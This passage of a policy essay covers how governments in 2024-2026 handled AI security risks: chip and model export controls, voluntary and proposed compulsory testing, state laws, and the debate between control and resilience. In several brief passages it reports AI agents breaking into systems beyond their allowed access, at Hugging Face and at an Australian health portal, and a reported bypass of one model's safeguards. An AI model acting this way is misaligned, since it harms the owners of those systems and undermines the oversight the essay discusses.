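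In 2024 an American congressional commission on China called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues share many of Aschenbrenner's worries about China but oppose such a project. They argue that satellites could easily spot its headquarters, that many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would not passively wait for the United States to dominate it. A modern project would be harder to hide than the original, which stayed secret for years, because it would need enormous data centres. If the main reason for state direction is a race for superintelligence, cheap weapons add little to the case, since a government can test models for virology skills without building them.

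### Are chips like uranium?

People in this debate often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Governments have been able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, and inspectors can measure how much of them a country has. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control advanced AI chips in the same way.

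Model weights have none of these properties. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 250-gigabyte model, about the size of Reflection AI's Beam when compressed, in roughly 33 minutes. The owner would still have the original, so an inventory would show nothing missing, and anyone with a copy could make more.

Large clusters of chips, like uranium plants, are hard to hide. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a data centre with tens of thousands of them uses a great deal of electricity and is visible from space. Inspectors could therefore plausibly count the places able to train a new frontier model.

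Governments would find it harder to stop people from training a model that only matches an old one. At the rates of progress in algorithms and chip speed that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023, the number of chips needed for a given ability, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only about 1,600 to 4,400 in three years, if training took the same amount of time.

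Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark scores. They conclude that controlling chips would substantially limit terrorists. But a terrorist doesn't need to train a model if someone else has published one. Running a published model takes a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it, and anyone can rent that many by the hour.

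The nuclear comparison is therefore most useful for agreements between states about large training projects, and least useful for the danger of cheap weapons, which comes from small groups running existing models.

### What does secrecy cost?

If security agencies take over AI development, outsiders will learn less about the risks. Some secrecy is hard to avoid. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* argues that the government must use frontier AI to find out what enemies could do with it. An interview published by the Hoover Institution compares this work to vaccine research, in which scientists have to develop a virus before they can develop a vaccine for it.

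But secrecy has gone badly wrong in this field before. Intelligence analysts overlooked tacit knowledge, and outside scholars such as Vogel pointed out the mistake. Secret defensive research also creates dangers. If the Justice Department was right, the anthrax letters came from inside an American army laboratory.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials may need to review models before release, but objects to the White House's plan to keep its review framework secret. She proposes that the government publish the level of ability that triggers a review and classify only its testing methods. Export controls on encryption have worked this way. The rules stated how long an encryption key could be, so companies could tell whether their products were within the limit without knowing how the government made its assessments.

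Hersman wants a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, where experts with security clearances from companies and intelligence agencies would exchange secret information and test models together. It would start with biology. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use but not users' identifiable records, and officials could not use the reports to punish a company. In *After Mythos*, the think tank IAPS similarly proposed putting the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in charge of collecting information on AI risks.

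Protection from punishment would encourage companies to admit that their safeguards had failed. But it would also prevent the people who knew most about a failure from acting on it as regulators. Because companies would help govern the centre, it could not serve as an independent check on them.

Other proposals try to provide that check. Richards and Arrington's *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (2026) argues that advanced AI has changed from commercial software into a strategic national asset and therefore needs independent oversight. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) suggests that outsiders could verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release models. Auditors with security clearances could examine secret tests and tell the public whether a company had passed, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

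### Would it make a race worse?

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that framing AI as a national security matter is itself dangerous. It draws on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders persuade people to accept exceptional measures by describing an issue as a threat to survival. On this view, leaders who put national security first make it harder for great powers to cooperate against a danger that threatens them all. It also argues that Aschenbrenner gives too little thought to a pause in development and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

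Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the race exists whatever people call it. They think a voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. But they also fear that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of an AI system rather than fall behind. If two countries each took a 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19%. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was reportedly willing to accept at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

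The United States has some reason to think it is in an AI race with China. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes American intelligence agencies as calling China "the most capable competitor" in AI. The same article argues that having better models a few months earlier has almost no military value, because armed forces need years to put a new model to use. If so, a country could spend several weeks testing a model without losing much of an advantage. Aschenbrenner would disagree, because he expects AI to speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes permanent.

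A policy that covers only dangerous AI abilities should intensify the race between the United States and China less than a state project would. Neither country gains if a terrorist group can make a virus, just as neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted terrorists to have plutonium. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as unsuitable for more general AI and suggests new arrangements that would separate military from civilian uses. Rivals could agree to keep AI's biological weapons abilities from the public while competing on everything else.

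### Who gains power?

A government that controls the best AI systems could use them against its own citizens or its political opponents. Dubach quotes Aschenbrenner's reply that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years and through crazy technological revolutions". But in 2026 officials used security powers in ways that were hard for outsiders to check. According to Rasser, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how its models would be used. Anthropic said that the June order, which also covered the company's foreign employees, gave no specific details of the security concern.

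Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks states will inevitably try to control AI, because they have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence. He calls his position "optimistic fatalism". He thinks the risks are real, but worries that intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" will control AI, and he wants security measures that spread power more widely.

Rasser proposes that Congress create a review agency with limited emergency powers and safeguards against political or commercial influence. Those limits matter because even a policy aimed at particular AI abilities can concentrate power if one minister can apply it by letter at short notice.

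Security rules may also favour the largest companies. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, OpenAI calls for public institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and says governments should set the rules. OpenAI may be sincere, but it could also afford to comply with such rules more easily than most of its rivals. If vetting staff and guarding computers costs $50 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 50% for one earning $100 million.

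An exemption for companies whose models fall below the threshold would solve much of this, but it wouldn't help a small company that built a frontier model. Rasser adds that not having an agency doesn't protect against corporate influence, since the June shutdown apparently began with one company's claims about another's models. Amazon also develops its own models.

### Resilience instead of control

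Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of the security approach. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, like electricity, and that governments should prepare for harm instead of trying to limit who has the technology. This preparation, which they call resilience, includes better software security, early warning systems and checks on dangerous materials.

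Critics of nonproliferation argue that it can't work for long, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It also leaves society exposed to a single failure. If a government has relied on restricting access to models and one leaks, there may be little else to stop an attack. And if everybody has to use the same few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone.

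Model refusals can't solve the problem either, in their view, because a user's intent is often unclear from the request. A persuasive email may be part of a marketing campaign or a fraud. They would therefore put the main defences where attacks happen, with measures such as email filters against fraud and screening by DNA suppliers against biological weapons.

Schneier reaches a similar conclusion in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, though he takes a much gloomier view of the threat. He thinks the years it takes to become a doctor or an engineer also teach people professional ethics, and that AI gives people the ability without this training. This resembles Amodei's argument that capable people seldom want to kill strangers. But Schneier expects guardrails and monitoring to delay the threat by "a few months at best", because people will pass around open models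 that have neither. He therefore puts his hope in using AI for defence.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explain which government actions worry them most. An action is more "extraordinary", and needs a better justification, if it:

- responds to harm that officials expect but nobody has yet demonstrated
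- restricts people who are not responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal democratic procedures.

They support voluntary testing before release, which scores low on this scale, if it gives defenders time to prepare. The June shutdown scores high on all three counts, even though it applied to only two models.

They fear that controls would become stricter as models became cheaper, and would eventually cover open-weight models and the publication of research. The American government similarly once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Security clearances would also hinder science. Hersman expects that only American citizens could get them, which would exclude many of the field's researchers.

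*AI as Normal Technology* is less convincing on biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor write that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because much of the information is already online. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, models helped novices with written and computing work far more than the internet alone did. The comparison is more convincing for laboratory work, where the 2025 trial found no significant benefit from models.

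Their optimism about computer security also depends on defenders keeping up, and Project Glasswing's slow start makes that doubtful. In their later essay, they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing AI would also slow defence while enemies kept working on attack.

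Righetti's central estimate of the added harm is about $100 billion a year. As a rough calculation, delaying the spread of the necessary ability by five months would prevent about $42 billion of that harm, once. Resilience in the form of a defence that permanently cut the harm by only 10% would prevent $10 billion every year, and more in total than the delay after a little over four years. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust these numbers, because they think probability estimates for AI risks have no sound basis. But the comparison doesn't depend on Righetti's figure, since doubling it would double both benefits.

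In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appeared, and that would not create an authority that hands power to a few companies. De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold for a review, and the Hoover Institution suggests testing open-weight models before release. Both measures should cost far less than a state AI project.

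Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult. Legislators have to fund it, and many agencies, hospitals and companies have to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a model with one order. Governments may therefore choose control because it is easier, and then waste the time it gives them. Even five months is long enough to repair a lot of software, but new vaccines and reliable DNA screening can take years. To have them in place before models can guide a novice through the laboratory work, governments have to start while that ability is still unproven.

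## What have governments done so far?

By December 2026, governments had tested many models and issued plenty of advice, but had passed few laws that bind AI developers. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, relies mainly on voluntary testing at the federal level. Binding safety rules come from a few American states and the European Union. Export law also gives the US federal government the much blunter power to cut off access to chips and even finished models.

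### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It told the US AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, to test frontier models before release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency was to run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department was to handle nuclear risks. Developers could choose whether to take part.

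Soon after returning to office, President Trump rescinded Biden's broader 2023 order on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But the testing office survived under a new name. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the testing for biological and cyber risks and also encouraged developers to release open-weight models. These two policies are in tension, because a test that finds a dangerous ability after such a release comes too late.

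On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up the current US system for testing AI models. Developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Officials finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

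The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes the framework as one for cybersecurity evaluations (Tam, in *United States*). Because the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell how far officials also test for biological risks. The 30-day limit suits cyber tests much better than biological ones. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took less than two days, and testers can do many runs at once. The wet-lab trial with novices took eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis. A reviewer with 30 days would have to judge biological risk mostly from written tests, which have been a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory.

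On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has called for "self-policing". Using an outside auditor is better than having a company assess itself, but only if the auditor can report bad findings without being penalised. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will keep working with them (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)).

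Five days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, because a recent executive order tells agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. IAPS had similarly proposed putting an intelligence chief in charge of collecting information on AI risks. Clayton's appointment doesn't in itself require AI developers to do anything.

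The most detailed federal guidance so far came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test AI agents. They include giving agents as little access as possible, routing their network traffic through a monitored gateway and building ways to stop them quickly. The guidance is about agents that take significant "uninstructed" actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker told the agent to do it. The guidance therefore seems to cover the break-in at Hugging Face but not GTG-1002's espionage campaign. Some of the precautions would help against both, but the document is more a response to the accidents of summer 2026 than to the fear of cheap weapons.

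### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and several bills would replace voluntary measures with legal duties. The American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 10 November, most directly addresses the concern that AI could make weapons cheap. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release. The NSA would test for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, after which the developer could release the model even if the NSA hadn't finished, as might happen if it were understaffed.

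The FRONTIER Act relies more on outside assessors. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that very large developers would have to hire federally licensed organisations to continuously assess whether the developers were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million.

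In September, senators of both parties were drafting a third, narrower bill. Senator Ted Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. None of these bills had become law by early December.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would grade AI models the way the Energy Department grades nuclear hazards. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and buildings, and check the safeguards while models were being developed.

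Grading a model is harder than grading a store of nuclear material because a model's measured ability depends heavily on its token budget, as AISI's cyber tests showed. The same model could land in different hazard classes depending on how many tokens examiners let it use, and new tools or further training could move it up a class after release. The proposal for resident examiners doesn't depend on solving this problem. It would also cover models that a company is still testing, and the Hugging Face attack began with such models.

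### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, and the attorney general can sue violators. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks.

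California's law covers biological and cyber weapons unevenly. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with making a biological weapon. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an intrusion that a criminal closely supervises may fall outside it.

The state has since passed two more laws, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory, cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state might also assign auditors to companies,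 which would ease the pressure that Saurous described.

The recommendation would require developers to show that they could shut their models down. A company can do this for a model on its own computers but not for copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators who adopt the recommendation would have to decide whether to exempt open-weight models or effectively ban the most capable ones.

### Other governments

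Britain's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and can't block a release. Its tests can show what a model is able to do and whether its safeguards work, as they did when AISI and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the two institutes published their assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

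Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%. But even one success means that an open-weight model can sometimes complete an attack of this kind. AISI had not reported such a success for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institutes warned defenders four days before the planned publication, and neither institute had the power to delay it.

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned in 2026 that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Schneier points out that their advice was what security professionals have recommended for decades, as the agencies admitted. The warning is not binding and doesn't cover biology.

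Australia is moving towards compulsory rules after an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian authorities until September. On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations, including better security for its own agencies, mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour and changes to criminal law. The same day, it announced plans for binding safety standards and a regulator to enforce them, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). A reporting duty might have made OpenAI disclose the breach sooner, but a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company is slow to notice.

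The European Union has the strongest legal powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not the most capable ones. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the companies still partly define what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. She wants them to publish those decisions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, much like the resident examiners in the American proposal.

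The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The dialogue creates no duties for developers, but it could still matter because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models and the Chinese government is best placed to restrict them.

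| Measure | Who checks | Biological or cyber misuse | Binding? | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal testing | Federal agencies | Cyber, biology unclear | No | Only if the developer volunteers |
| White House accord | Internal and external auditors | Safety in general | No | Only the six signatories |
| California's frontier AI law | State officials, from company reports | Both | Yes | Covers developers, not people who download |
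| AISI testing | AISI | Both | No | Can test them but can't stop a release |
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Both | Yes | Covers developers of the most capable ones |
| Five Eyes statement | Nobody | Cyber | No | None |
| US chip controls | Commerce Department | Neither directly | Yes | Can slow training, hardly affects use |

### Controlling chips

Since October 2022, the United States has required sellers to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls aim to slow China's training of frontier models, and they affect biological and cyber misuse only indirectly.

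US policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced caps on imported computing power. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. In December 2025, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

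In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. An interim rule addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to get restricted chips to China, and on six other Southeast Asian firms. Members of both parties want the annual defence bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

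Even strict export controls on chips would do little to stop someone from running a published model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about ten could hold the model. Export officials can't realistically monitor everyone who rents ten chips, though they may be able to track a shipment of 100,000.

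### Controlling models, and what it does to allies

Biden's January 2025 rule was also the first to put model weights under export control. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations and did not cover open-weight models. In practice, the rule's successor was a letter of 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

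According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators see this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model. If the bypass that Amazon researchers reportedly found did expose the models' full hacking skills, officials had a serious reason to act fast. But they had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. On 26 June they exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, and on 1 July international users regained access to Fable, with tighter safeguards.

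The shutdown itself created a security problem for allies. Companies that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Defenders lost tools for finding flaws, while attackers with an open-weight model could keep using it. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Allies would find it much harder to build their own frontier models, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such systems. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional projects and open-weight models that allies can run on their own computers.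 Open-weight models would reduce allies' dependence on the United States, but many of the strongest are Chinese, and China could also restrict future ones.

The controls on models also leave a gap because they apply only when a company gives somebody access. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so neither an export licence nor a pre-release review would have stopped them.

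### How well do the measures fit the danger?

The case for involving security agencies is strongest where governments know things that companies don't, or where a foreign state might steal a model. Federal testing and the new intelligence-led force could help in the first case, but the secrecy around them makes it hard to know whether they do. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but sets no standard for that protection.

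Much of the federal activity in 2026 was about hacking and runaway agents. Governments are doing less about biological weapons, which could do the most harm and take the longest to prepare for. The main new binding measure against biological misuse is November's DNA screening policy, which applies to federally funded buyers whichever model they use. The imbalance partly reflects the evidence, because AI agents have broken into real networks and nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to a language model.

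Open-weight models remain the largest gap in regulation. A law can require developers to test a model before publishing it, as the European rules can, but no measure in force can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Congress is considering the China FIREWALL Act, which would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. That may protect officials' data, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from downloading a model.
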